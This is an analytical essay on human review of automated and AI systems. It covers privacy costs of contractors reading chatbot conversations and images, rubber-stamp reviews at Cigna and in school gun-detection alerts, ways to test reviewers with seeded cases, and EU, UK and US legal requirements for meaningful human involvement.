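Voice assistants caused a similar surprise two years later. In *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*, Smith (2025) recalls reports that Apple's contractors regularly heard sensitive recordings from Siri and that thousands of people reviewed clips from Amazon's Alexa. Microsoft's contractors heard children whose Xbox consoles had started recording by accident, so the children could not have consented to being recorded.

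The practice continued with chatbots. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was paying hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes in full. A contractor summarises what the user wanted, then scores several versions of the reply from one to seven, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*. Among other things, OpenAI wants replies with less flattery and fewer emojis. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* notes that this work is separate from the checks for users who may hurt someone.

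The contractors who review ChatGPT conversations do not see usernames, but they see a summary of the user's earlier chats, which can include a location. Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation secret. In a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users by Tran, Lu and colleagues, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher rating than they gave email. Nearly half had discussed their health with a chatbot.

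OpenAI makes chats available for this kind of review by default on its Free, Plus and Pro plans. Users can turn the setting off, but doing so does not withdraw chats OpenAI has already collected. When the news site 404 Media asked where OpenAI had told users that people might read their chats, OpenAI did not answer. After 404 Media published its story, OpenAI pointed to a page on its site that mentions human review to "improve model performance".

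Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, compares OpenAI's reported practice with that of other companies. Anthropic uses human review for users who opt in, and Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats. She also argues that OpenAI had a duty to inform users in Europe. In September 2025 the EU's highest court held that this duty applies before an organisation passes data on, even if the recipient cannot identify anyone, so removing usernames would not excuse a company from telling people. However, the case was about an EU agency and did not settle whether telling people on a help page is enough.

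Two weeks after the Project Lily story, 404 Media reported that contractors also review photographs that people upload to Microsoft's Copilot for editing. Each contractor sees the original, the user's instructions and two edited versions, and picks the better one. One contractor said faces stay visible, according to Digital Trends' *Copilot photo uploads can reach human reviewers, and faces reportedly aren’t blurred*. Some users had asked for shorter skirts or sexual poses. The woman in such a photograph may never have used Copilot, and may not know that the picture or the request exists.

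Human review of Copilot intrudes on people's privacy without doing much to protect them. Windows Central's *From AI breast enlargement to She-Hulk porn, human reviewers are being inundated* reports that contractors judge whether Copilot did what the user asked, and that Microsoft does not ask them to flag harmful requests. One contractor who received a set of upskirt photographs asked for a way to mark unsafe content.

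Microsoft said it uses customer data as its terms describe. It has promised to blur faces before training AI on uploaded images, but that promise may not cover human rating, according to 凤凰网's *报告称微软Copilot承包商可查看用户上传的照片、AI提示词等* (2026). For an older version of Copilot, Microsoft did disclose that it used human review to improve the product and to check suspected violations, and users could not opt out of the checks for violations. Mynavi News' *Copilotのプロンプトや画像、人間の委託作業員がレビュー* (2026) says it is unclear whether the disclosed review and the image rating are the same programme. 404 Media did not establish how many uploads reach contractors.

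### Leaks and failed filters

Once images leave a company, keeping its privacy promises depends on everyone who handles them. In 2020 iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, collected pictures from test machines in people's homes. Workers in Venezuela labelled the objects in them and shared at least 15 of the images in online groups where they discussed work. One showed a woman on the toilet and another a child, according to MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023). HotHardware reported that iRobot had sent more than two million images to the labelling company, Scale AI. The 15 images are a tiny share of that total, but reporters may not know about every leak.

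The testers had agreed that iRobot could use their images for machine learning. The general agreements they showed reporters did not mention that people would look at the images, although iRobot said testers signed more specific terms for labelling projects. One tester, a software engineer called Greg, had expected people to see only the exceptions that software could not handle. That would have been deferral, but iRobot needed people to label the ordinary images too.

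Another tester, Igor, thought the company had been open about recording but objected that a contractor could export the pictures. iRobot had asked testers to remove anything sensitive, including children, from the rooms the robot cleaned. That is hard for a family to do while a camera moves around the floor, and a tester's signature does not give consent for everyone else in the house.

Removing personal details is hard. Four contractors told Business Insider in 2025 that they often saw unredacted personal data in chats with Meta's chatbot, more often than in similar work for other companies. They described names, phone numbers, selfies and explicit photographs. Two of the four had seen selfies, according to *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies* (Shibu, 2025).

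Some of this was probably deliberate. Meta told Smith that it limits what contractors see but allows them some personal information on projects that tailor the chatbot to individual users. That work needs details such as a user's hobbies and family, so a filter can't remove them all. Four people's accounts are too few to show how often identifiers get through, or whether Meta's filter is worse than others. OpenAI admits that its own filter, which removes names, addresses and phone numbers, can miss unusual identifiers and details that matter only in context, especially in short chats.

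### Reading pupils' files

School monitoring is safety review, like OpenAI's, but it covers children who often have no choice about using the system. Gaggle, an American company, scans what pupils write in their school accounts. When its software detects signs of dangers such as self-harm or violence, a human reviewer decides whether to alert the school.

In 2025 the Seattle Times and the Associated Press reported that a school district in Vancouver, Washington, had accidentally given them nearly 3,500 unredacted documents when they asked for records about Gaggle, its monitoring software. In the documents, pupils had written about depression, bullying and suicide. Neither the software nor its reviewers caused the release, but the district could release the documents only because the monitoring had collected them.

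The Associated Press also examined more than 1,200 alerts that Gaggle sent to schools in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. School officials considered almost two-thirds of them non-issues, and more than 200 were false alarms about homework. Human reviewers evidently let many false alarms through. Some alerts that officials dismissed may still have been worth checking, since school staff would rather ask a healthy pupil an awkward question than overlook a suicidal one.

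Alerts about violence can do more damage. Police in Tennessee arrested a 13-year-old girl and held her in jail overnight after Gaggle flagged an offensive joke she had made in a chat with classmates. Her mother said the rest of the conversation made clear that the joke was not a threat. A reviewer can intrude on a child's privacy by reading her messages and still not protect her from the consequences of a false alarm.

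### Tumbler Ridge and the decision to call the police

The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI employees read Jesse Van Rootselaar's flagged conversations in June 2025, eight months before the shooting in Tumbler Ridge. The employees saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others" and recommended contacting the Canadian police. Managers applied what a spokesperson later called a "higher threshold" and decided against it.

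Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a meeting that summer in which OpenAI staff discussed about ten cases to decide when to contact the police. Investigators wanted to contact the police far more often than the 15 to 30 times a year then typical. The legal team argued for giving users more privacy, a view that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly expressed too. The company also said that officers arriving unannounced can distress a young person and their family.

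Two other cases from the meeting show how hard it was for OpenAI to decide which users to report without knowing what they would go on to do. It had reported a Tennessee pupil who seemed to be planning a school shooting. It did not report a Texas teenager who spent hours role-playing a school shooting with ChatGPT, and who had uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself with a gun. Employees know of no violence by the Texas teenager since. That does not prove that OpenAI was right not to report him, just as the Tumbler Ridge shooting does not prove that everyone who writes such things is dangerous.

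Even so, the evidence in the Texas case went well beyond violent words, and a threshold that excluded it was very high. O'Leary told the Canadian government that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible. They no longer require a user to mention a target, a method and a time, and mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. Some of these changes began several months before her letter of February 2026, so the shooting cannot have been their only cause.

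OpenAI then reported more than 200 law enforcement referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The earlier rate of 15 to 30 a year works out to between four and eight a quarter, so the new rate was at least 25 times higher. But the earlier figure comes from press reports, and OpenAI may count referrals differently. OpenAI did not say how many users or flags the 200 came from.

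OpenAI says the referrals are disrupting violent plots, but it has not published how many led to arrests or turned out to be mistaken. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027. A useful report would separate cases where the police found a plan, cases where they found nothing and cases where OpenAI never learned the outcome.

In one case that OpenAI cited, police in Brazil arrested a farmer whom they accused of discussing with ChatGPT, over two months, plans to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil. Authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over his questions without ChatGPT's answers. The referral may have saved the boy's life, but if the man is innocent, he lost nearly two months of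 freedom and contact with his son.

Lawsuits may now push OpenAI towards reporting more people. Families of the Tumbler Ridge victims have filed seven, and the province of British Columbia sued in September 2026. The province also wants OpenAI to publish the conversation logs, according to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*. People whom OpenAI wrongly reports would find it harder to sue, because a frightening police visit is weaker grounds for a lawsuit than a death, and they may never find out who reported them.

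More review before a referral can protect privacy as well as reduce it. If the service in the message-scanning example reported every message that a single reviewer confirmed, it would report about 500 innocent people to the police each day. Adding a second reader, and a third when the first two disagree, would cut this to about 72 if readers make their mistakes independently. Reviewers would read harmless messages about 10,900 more times a day, or 26 times for each wrongful report they prevented. Most people would probably accept this extra reading in exchange for fewer wrongful reports.

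### When no employee has looked

A company's review can also affect what the police may do without a judge's permission. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four of Wilson's email attachments to images that an employee had identified as child sexual abuse material. Google reported the attachments without anyone there opening them. A police investigator opened them without a warrant, then used what he saw to get one.

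The Fourth Amendment to the American constitution limits government searches, but not searches by private companies acting on their own. If a company has already examined a file, the police can generally repeat that examination without a warrant, but they cannot go further. The prosecution argued that the investigator who viewed the files was only repeating Google's search, because Google had already matched them to known images. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court covering the western states, disagreed because the investigator learned exactly what the files showed, while Google knew only that they matched. The court overturned the federal conviction.

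Other federal appeals courts had already reached the opposite conclusion about similar matches, so the rule depends on the region. Under *Wilson*, when a company skips human review, one fewer stranger sees the file and the police need a warrant to open it. The user may lose both protections if an employee looks first.

Companies still have reason to read flags before sending them to the police. The software in *Wilson* compared attachments with specific known images, and such matches are rarely wrong. A threat classifier has to interpret new words, and if nobody at the company read its flags in the message-scanning example, the police would have to sort through 9,990 harmless messages a day. Company staff could confirm a threat and, except in an emergency, wait for a warrant before handing anything over.

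### Protections and their effect on accuracy

#### Blurring

The simplest protection is to hide the private parts of a case, but software can miss them. Kaur and colleagues found personal information in 7.37% of the 47,005 photographs they examined from VizWiz, the service that answered blind people's questions. They ran a leading face detector on a sample, and it flagged only 47 of the 126 images that contained a face. Detectors have probably improved since 2017, but a blind user still cannot check the photograph before sending it.

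Software that blurs private details can hide information the worker needs. A blind person who photographs a medicine bottle wants the worker to read the drug's name but not the patient's. Blurring every number on a bank statement would hide the account number, but also the customer service number the user may be looking for. Blurring faces would remove the evidence a reviewer needs to check a face match.

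#### Splitting a case among workers

Kaur and colleagues tried to preserve the useful parts of an image by having people decide what to hide, without letting anyone see the whole image. The method depends on people recognising what kind of thing they are looking at before they can tell whose it is. Everyone who saw a fifth of a face knew it was a face. When workers had to pick the person out of six photographs, only 13% of those who had seen one of three pieces of the face succeeded, compared with about 60% of those who had seen the whole face and about 17% expected from random guessing.

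Very small pieces cause a different problem, because only 40% of workers recognised a tenth of a face as a face. The researchers' system, CrowdMask, therefore works in stages:

1. It cuts the image into 16 small pieces and asks workers whether each contains anything private.
2. It covers the pieces they mark, then shows new workers six larger pieces with the covers in place.
3. It repeats this with three still larger pieces and sends the covered image to whoever will answer the user's question.

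The first stage might remove a name badge and the second a face, before anyone can see them together. In tests on four images, the later stages helped a great deal.

| Method | Private areas covered | Covered areas that were private |
|---|---|---|
| Small pieces only, 50% of workers agree | 62.0% | 46.2% |
| All three sizes, 50% agree | 94.8% | 38.2% |
| All three sizes, 80% agree | 66.5% | 52.9% |

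At the most protective setting, more than 60% of the covered area was harmless. Workers could often still do the original job, and 27 of 30 correctly answered a simple question about a covered image. When workers were given only examples of what to hide, they covered more than half the image in five of six runs. Telling them what the final question would be produced better results.

Kaur and colleagues estimated that this protection cost $3.25 an image, or about $1 at the American minimum wage, compared with about seven cents for a VizWiz question. They could check 17% fewer pieces by asking workers to predict what lay next to the piece they saw. For example, someone who sees a pair of shoulders can guess that there is a face above them.

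Splitting also fails if workers put the pieces back together. Kaur and colleagues thought this unlikely, because workers tend to side with the people who give them tasks when someone organises an attack. That is less reassuring given that the Roomba labellers already swapped images in online groups. In a 2014 study that Kaur and colleagues cite, Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar found that they could hire workers to copy a credit card number out of another task, although some refused. A dishonest outsider may therefore be able to use honest-looking tasks to get crowd workers to pass on private information from their other work.

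The researchers suggested splitting text in the same way, a few words at a time. That might work for finding a phone number, but it works badly for judging threats. A worker who saw only "blowing the airport sky high" would miss the complaint about a closed airport that made Paul Chambers's tweet a joke. For some jobs, the service doesn't need to show workers private text at all. WearMail, another system that Kaur and colleagues describe, asks workers for examples of the kind of information a user wants, then has software search the user's email for it.

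#### Removing names

Raters who judge whether a reply is too flattering rarely need to know who received it, so Project Lily loses little by removing names. Threat reviewers may need names, because the meaning of a message can depend on who sent it, as it did in the Chambers case.

A service could hide names on the first reading and reveal them only if the reviewer thinks the message is a threat. In the message-scanning example, reviewers would then see the names behind about 500 harmless messages a day instead of 9,990. This assumes reviewers are as accurate without names, which the service would need to test with seeded cases. Reviewers might dismiss more real threats if they could not see, for example, that the sender had threatened the same person before.

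#### Vetted staff and access controls

A company can check the background of its own staff and dismiss those who break the rules, which is difficult with anonymous crowd workers, but it usually has to pay more for such staff and choose from fewer people. Project Lily's contractors reportedly earn over $50 an hour. At $50 an hour, one reader per flag would cost $24,400 a day in the example, instead of $7,320. A small vetted team may also lack someone who knows a particular language or slang, and its members may share more blind spots than strangers would.

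Access logs record who opened each case, which makes a leak easier to trace. They need not reduce accuracy, because they do not change what a reviewer sees, but they cannot stop someone from photographing the screen. Blocking copying and outside websites gives stronger protection, but a reviewer who cannot search for a suspicious phrase may not discover that it is a song lyric.

#### Consent

Asking permission works best for quality rating, because a company can improve its chatbot using only conversations from people who agree. But those people may differ from the people who refuse. If people with health problems are more likely to refuse, raters will see fewer medical conversations, and the model may improve less on medical questions, where mistakes matter most.

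Safety review cannot depend on users' consent, because a person planning an attack would refuse. Asking for consent would also distort random audits, because such people would drop out of the sample. A service can still tell users plainly that people may read flagged or randomly chosen messages. Some users will then avoid discussing violence even when they need help. That is a real loss, but keeping the review secret only delays it until a newspaper reveals the practice.

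### The reviewers' own privacy

Protecting users' privacy often requires monitoring reviewers. A log that shows who opened a message also shows when each reviewer worked, how quickly they decided and when they took a break. A company could use the log to investigate leaks, or to hurry reviewers who already have too little time for each case.

Checks on crowd workers can intrude further on privacy. Sehgal and colleagues measured copied answers using workers' ChatGPT histories, which may be as private as anything the workers review. Kaur and colleagues also cite a paper whose title states that Mechanical Turk is not anonymous. A service could limit the intrusion by collecting only what each check needs, deleting it soon afterwards and telling workers what it will collect before they accept a task.

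Strict monitoring of reviewers can also keep the public from learning about review. The Project Lily story relied on leaked documents and real prompts, and reporters obtained the Roomba images because labellers had shared them. Both leaks exposed private material to more people, but users also learned from them that strangers were viewing their data. A company that can trace every leak can identify whistleblowers as easily as careless reviewers. If reviewers had a protected way to complain to an outside regulator, who could then inspect the logs, they could report problems without copying anyone's messages.

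## Telling real review from a rubber stamp

Human review does not justify the wages and the lost privacy if reviewers do not really judge the cases. An organisation can have a named person approve every decision and still let through all of the machine's mistakes. To catch them, the reviewer needs time, competence, information beyond the machine's answer and the authority to overturn that answer. The reviewer's decision must then take effect. Review can fail if any one of these five conditions is missing.

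### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, signed such denials in batches. A system called PXDX compared each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for it, and marked the claim for denial if the patient's diagnosis was not on the list. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50 denials.

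Internal records showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, which comes to 100 hours of work. At two minutes each, as in the message-scanning example, the same reviews would have taken 10,000 hours. One doctor signed about 121,000 denials in two months.

More time alone would hardly have helped the doctors catch more mistakes. Former employees said the doctors did not see the patients' files, so they knew only that the software had found a mismatch.

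On paper, the doctors had the competence and authority to approve a claim. But Cigna sent them a monthly scorecard showing how many PXDX cases they had cleared. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team developed the system, said reviewing each rejection by hand would mean hiring many more doctors.

Muney also said the list picked out only claims that Cigna had a right to deny, but the case of Nick van Terheyden suggests that this was not always true. Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test, calling it medically unnecessary, although the test had confirmed the deficiency his doctor suspected. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no earlier record of a deficiency. An outside doctor then read his medical record and overturned the refusal, seven months after the test. If Cigna had a right to deny every claim on the list, opening the files would be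 a waste of money, and Cigna could tell patients that a computer had applied a rule.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings but did not answer detailed questions about the figures.

### A clarinet in Florida

ZeroEyes sells schools software that scans camera footage for guns. Its employees, hired for their military or police experience, check each alert before the company passes it on. On 9 December 2025 they confirmed an alert about a man in camouflage with a suspected rifle at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. The school locked down while police searched it. The person was a pupil in costume carrying a clarinet, according to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025).

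The clarinet was easier to mistake for a gun than the headlines suggested. WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet* reports that the boy was wearing a tactical vest and, according to the police, held the clarinet like a shouldered rifle. But dispatchers who looked at the footage again told the officer during the search that the object was probably an instrument. The school was also holding a themed dress-up day. Someone in the building could have told the reviewers that, but a phone call would delay the response if the gun were real.

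Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, denied that the company had made an error. He told the Post that sending the police was "better" than not sending them, and that police chiefs and school superintendents want an alert if there is "a fraction of a doubt". This position is coherent. If failing to report a gunman is 1,000 times as bad as a needless police response, a reviewer should report anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being a gun.

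Under that policy, however, a reviewer removes only the plainly harmless alerts, so "a person has checked this" no longer means that there is probably a gun. Officers who think it does may arrive expecting to shoot. The ratio of 1,000 to 1 may also be too high, because armed officers can hurt someone. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network, which advises schools, told the Post that false reports risk "alarm fatigue". ZeroEyes could keep its low threshold and reduce these dangers by telling the police how sure the reviewer is.

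Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union argued that a reviewer who has been told by a computer that an object is a gun, and has seconds to decide, will lean towards agreeing. Automation bias and the company's policy then both make an alert more likely, and outsiders cannot tell which of them produced a given alert.

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

Seven weeks before the clarinet incident, a rival system flagged a pupil holding a bag of crisps at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Staff at Omnilert, the company that makes the system, reviewed the image first and approved the alert. A company spokesperson said that the image closely resembled a gun and that staff had "verified and forwarded" it within seconds, according to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*. The school district's own reviewers then correctly decided that there was no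 gun, but the police still came.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the district's timeline. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a police liaison had cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first patrol arrived at 7:23. Officers with guns drawn detained 16-year-old Taki Allen and three friends.

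Maryland's inspector general for education later found that the principal had opened the alert from a text message and zoomed in on the pupil's hand in the video. The cancellation also came as a text, and a person studying the video on a phone could easily miss it. The Baltimore Banner reported that the principal told investigators she noticed it only after the police had cleared the grounds. The four pupils sued in November 2026, and their complaint alleges that she overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. No court has ruled on the allegations.

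On either account, the cancellation changed the alert's status in Omnilert's software, but the original image remained available to the 15 people who had received it, and any of them could still call the police. Omnilert now says that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". Software could help by replacing the image with a cancellation notice, and a dispatcher could check with the safety office before sending a patrol. The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts and that staff view them in the app instead of relying on texts.

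### Competence and authority

Organisations often assume that reviewers are competent. The district said it had trained principals in person before switching Omnilert on, but the inspector general could not confirm this because the district provided no attendance records. Even training may not be enough. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites a study in which police in London judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Passport officers did no better than students at picking faces from a list.

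Reviewers who can only make recommendations lack authority. The OpenAI employees who read Jesse Van Rootselaar's conversations wanted to contact the police, but managers made the final decision. Reviewers can reasonably pass a case up if whoever decides also considers the evidence. If a manager only applies a policy to a summary, someone who knows less than the reviewer is making the real decision.

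### Why the override rate proves little

Two reviewers with the same override rate can differ widely in accuracy. If a machine is wrong in 20 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, a perfect reviewer overrides those 20, and someone who rejects 20 answers at random has the same 2% override rate.

| Reviewer | Answers approved | Errors caught | Errors left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 98% | 20 | 0 |
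| Rejects 20 answers at random | 98% | Usually 0 or 1 | About 39 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 | 20 |

On average, 0.4 of the random reviewer's 20 rejected answers will be wrong, and there is about a 94% chance that the reviewer catches at most one error. The other rejections replace right answers with wrong ones, so the random reviewer does more damage than the rubber stamp.

Green notes that guidance from European data protection authorities and the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) nevertheless suggests that a decision may count as fully automated if reviewers agree with the machine too often. If a service responded by requiring reviewers to reject 5% of answers, the perfect reviewer would have to overturn 30 correct ones.

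The rejection rate limits how many errors a reviewer can have caught. If 20 of a machine's 1,000 answers are wrong, a reviewer who rejects five answers has caught at most five of those errors. But an outsider can use this limit only if they know how often the machine is wrong, and even then the rate doesn't show whether the five rejections were right.

### Testing reviewers with seeded cases

Seeded cases are a better test. If a reviewer catches 10 out of 50 known errors, the estimated catch rate is 20%. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval is wide, at about 11% to 33% by Wilson's method. It is still narrow enough for a decision, since even at 33% the reviewer would miss two errors in three. Catching 40 out of 200 would narrow the interval to about 15% to 26%.

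The test must also include answers the machine got right, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 50 errors. If the machine is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases, a reviewer who catches 20% of the errors corrects four. That reviewer improves on the machine's results only if they overturn fewer than four of the 980 right answers.

Threat image projection, used in airport security, is a working model for testing reviewers. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. It records a success if the screener reports the threat and a miss if the screener passes the bag. After a success, the software displays a message that the threat was not real. Screeners know that this happens but not when, so the airport can measure their performance during ordinary work. Screeners also get feedback they would otherwise rarely have, because real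 bombs are so uncommon.

A threat-review service could copy this, but it would need to choose carefully how many errors to plant. If one case in 100 is a planted error, a reviewer who reads 180 messages a day will take 28 working days to see 50 of them. The team of 61 would see that many in half a day, but a team average can hide a few people who catch nothing. Planting more errors would produce individual results sooner, but it would also make errors more common. Because people miss more of what they seldom see, the results would then overstate how well reviewers do on ordinary days.

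The planted errors should resemble the machine's real ones. Mistakes that audits and successful appeals have uncovered are a good source, while errors invented for the test may be too obvious. The service must also be able to stop a planted case before anyone acts on it. At Kenwood, ten police employees received the alert along with the school staff, so a planted picture of a gun could have brought a patrol to the school.

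The ICO's *Human review*, a checklist for organisations that use AI, lists "mystery shopping" exercises as an optional way to make sure reviewers' input is meaningful. These exercises, which are close to seeded cases, give reviewers deliberately misleading information. Under the checklist, organisations should also log each override with its reasons, keep caseloads manageable and have a way to reopen decisions if one reviewer turns out to be unreliable.

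### Time logs, blind second reviews and appeals

A time log can expose a rubber stamp but cannot prove that a review was real. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, but a reviewer who keeps one open for two minutes may not be reading it either. Setting a minimum time doesn't solve this, because reviewers can leave the file open until the time has passed. Logs are more useful if they show which documents the reviewer opened. The organisation should also look at individual cases as well as the average, because someone who spends ten minutes on one case in ten and two seconds on each of the others averages about a minute.

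In a blind second review, another person judges a random sample of the same cases without seeing the machine's answer or the first reviewer's. Suppose the first reviewers reject ten of the machine's answers in a sample of 1,000, and the second reviewers disagree with the machine on those ten and 50 more. An expert then examines the 50 and finds that the machine was wrong in 15. The first reviewers had therefore approved 15 errors that a person could catch. The second reviewers were mistaken about the other 35, perhaps because they lacked the machine's help. Without the expert, the organisation might blame automation bias for all 50. The 15 is a minimum, because this check doesn't find errors that both reviewers miss.

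Successful appeals give another minimum. In May 2023 a congressional committee asked Cigna for documents about PXDX. Its chair noted that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, private plans that offer the government's cover for older people, appealed about one in five refusals to approve treatment in advance. About 80% of those appeals succeeded, ProPublica reported. Appeals therefore overturned around 16% of all the refusals, and might have overturned more if more members had appealed. Some appeals may have succeeded because the patient sent new documents, which would not show that the first reviewer had been careless. An insurer could identify those cases by recording whether the deciding evidence was already in the file at the first review.

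Those refusals were not PXDX denials, and people appeal far fewer decisions when the sums are small. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PXDX denial. If patients had appealed 5% of the 300,000 denials and won every time, 285,000 would still have stood. Across American insurers, customers appealed only about 0.2% of more than 49 million denials in 2021, according to PBS News Hour.

### What the law requires

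#### The European Union

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but even then the person can usually ask for human intervention. Under a literal reading of "solely", an organisation could avoid the rule by having someone click a button, so the official guidance requires oversight that is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture".

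In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber, which had closed drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court examined what they had done and found the reviews to be "only a symbolic act", in the words of Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions. Uber had closed the accounts without any personal contact, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, so its reviewers never heard the drivers' side. Uber also said its decisions were final, as BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* notes.

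*Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that the drivers had asked the court for information, and that it largely granted their requests in this and two related cases. The finding about symbolic review therefore mattered more for learning how the algorithms had judged them than for getting their jobs back. In a newer collective claim, published on Rechtspraak, the Dutch courts' website, the claimants argue that Uber also breaks Article 22 by setting pay and allocating rides with no human involvement.

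The EU's highest court widened the rule in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company Schufa. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Article 22 can therefore still apply when a bank employee signs the refusal.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, which include many recruitment tools, to build them so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject an answer and stop the system. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it doesn't set a minimum share of errors that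 they must catch.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

#### The United Kingdom

The UK wrote the test into statute in 2025. Under the new Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Employers may still make such decisions in many cases, but Article 22C requires them to provide safeguards, including ways to contest the result and have a person intervene.

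The test in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its 2026 findings on automated recruitment, is whether a person can influence the decision before it applies and has the "authority, discretion and competence" to change it. Most employers told the ICO that their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose whom to take forward, but the evidence suggested otherwise. In one case study, a tool rated candidates red, amber or green. The manager had been trained to review every score, but in practice read the green applications and some of the amber ones, and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them.

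The ICO concluded that the manager had rubber-stamped the red rejections, so these were solely automated even though a person had clicked on each. The test therefore applies to each candidate, not to the process as a whole. This also matters for accuracy, because a manager who reads only the green applications can correct the tool when it overrates someone but will never find a good candidate it marked red. The ICO also decided that helping to design the scoring did not count as human involvement, because the designers did that work before any candidate applied.

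#### The United States

In the United States, legal duties depend more on the state and the industry. Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of important government decisions that use facial recognition, as Green notes. California requires insurers to investigate claims in a "thorough, fair and objective" way. Two Cigna members relied on that rule in a 2023 class action, The Hospitalist reported. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that a doctor who rubber-stamped the software's output would have difficulty complying with state law.

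### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green surveyed 41 laws and other policy documents on government algorithms and thinks most such rules do harm. Twenty of the documents restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" involvement without defining it precisely. All of them assume that people can oversee algorithms. Green argues that the evidence mostly shows the opposite, since people follow wrong advice, override good advice and often trust a system more when it comes with explanations, even if it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

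Green argues that if people cannot correct a bad system, a rule requiring them to try mainly makes the system look safe. His leading example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court worried about the program's errors and biases, but relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction, because a score that is not allowed to change any sentence is useless, and one that is allowed to must be good enough to do so. The court could reply that a score may tip a borderline case without deciding it alone. Judges would still have to work out when to distrust a program whose mistakes they cannot see.

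Green also objects that these rules shift the blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. The response in Baltimore County was similar. The superintendent and Omnilert both said that the system had worked as designed, and the district's main remedy was to retrain its staff.

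Green would require a government agency to justify an algorithm in a written report before adopting it. Green would ban some uses, including police facial recognition, however accurate the software was. For other uses, the algorithm's role would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much the decision calls for individual judgement.

| | Little need for individual judgement | Great need for individual judgement |
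|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if tests show a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides mostly or entirely alone | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if tests show a benefit |

If the agency planned to rely on reviewers, it would have to show by experiment that they could do the job, testing members of the public first and then the staff who would use the system. It would keep monitoring them afterwards. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the report before the agency could start. Green models this approval step on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

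### How far the critique holds

Green's evidence is strongest for reviewers who see only what the machine saw. He acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many of the algorithm's errors, and Baltimore County is another counterexample. Omnilert has sent the school district's staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police, according to the inspector general. Without reviewers, armed officers might have gone to schools for thousands of false alarms. Green could answer that the district would never have bought a system with so many false alarms if it had not trusted people to catch them. Both points can be true, because review can make a poor system safer while also making officials more willing to buy it.

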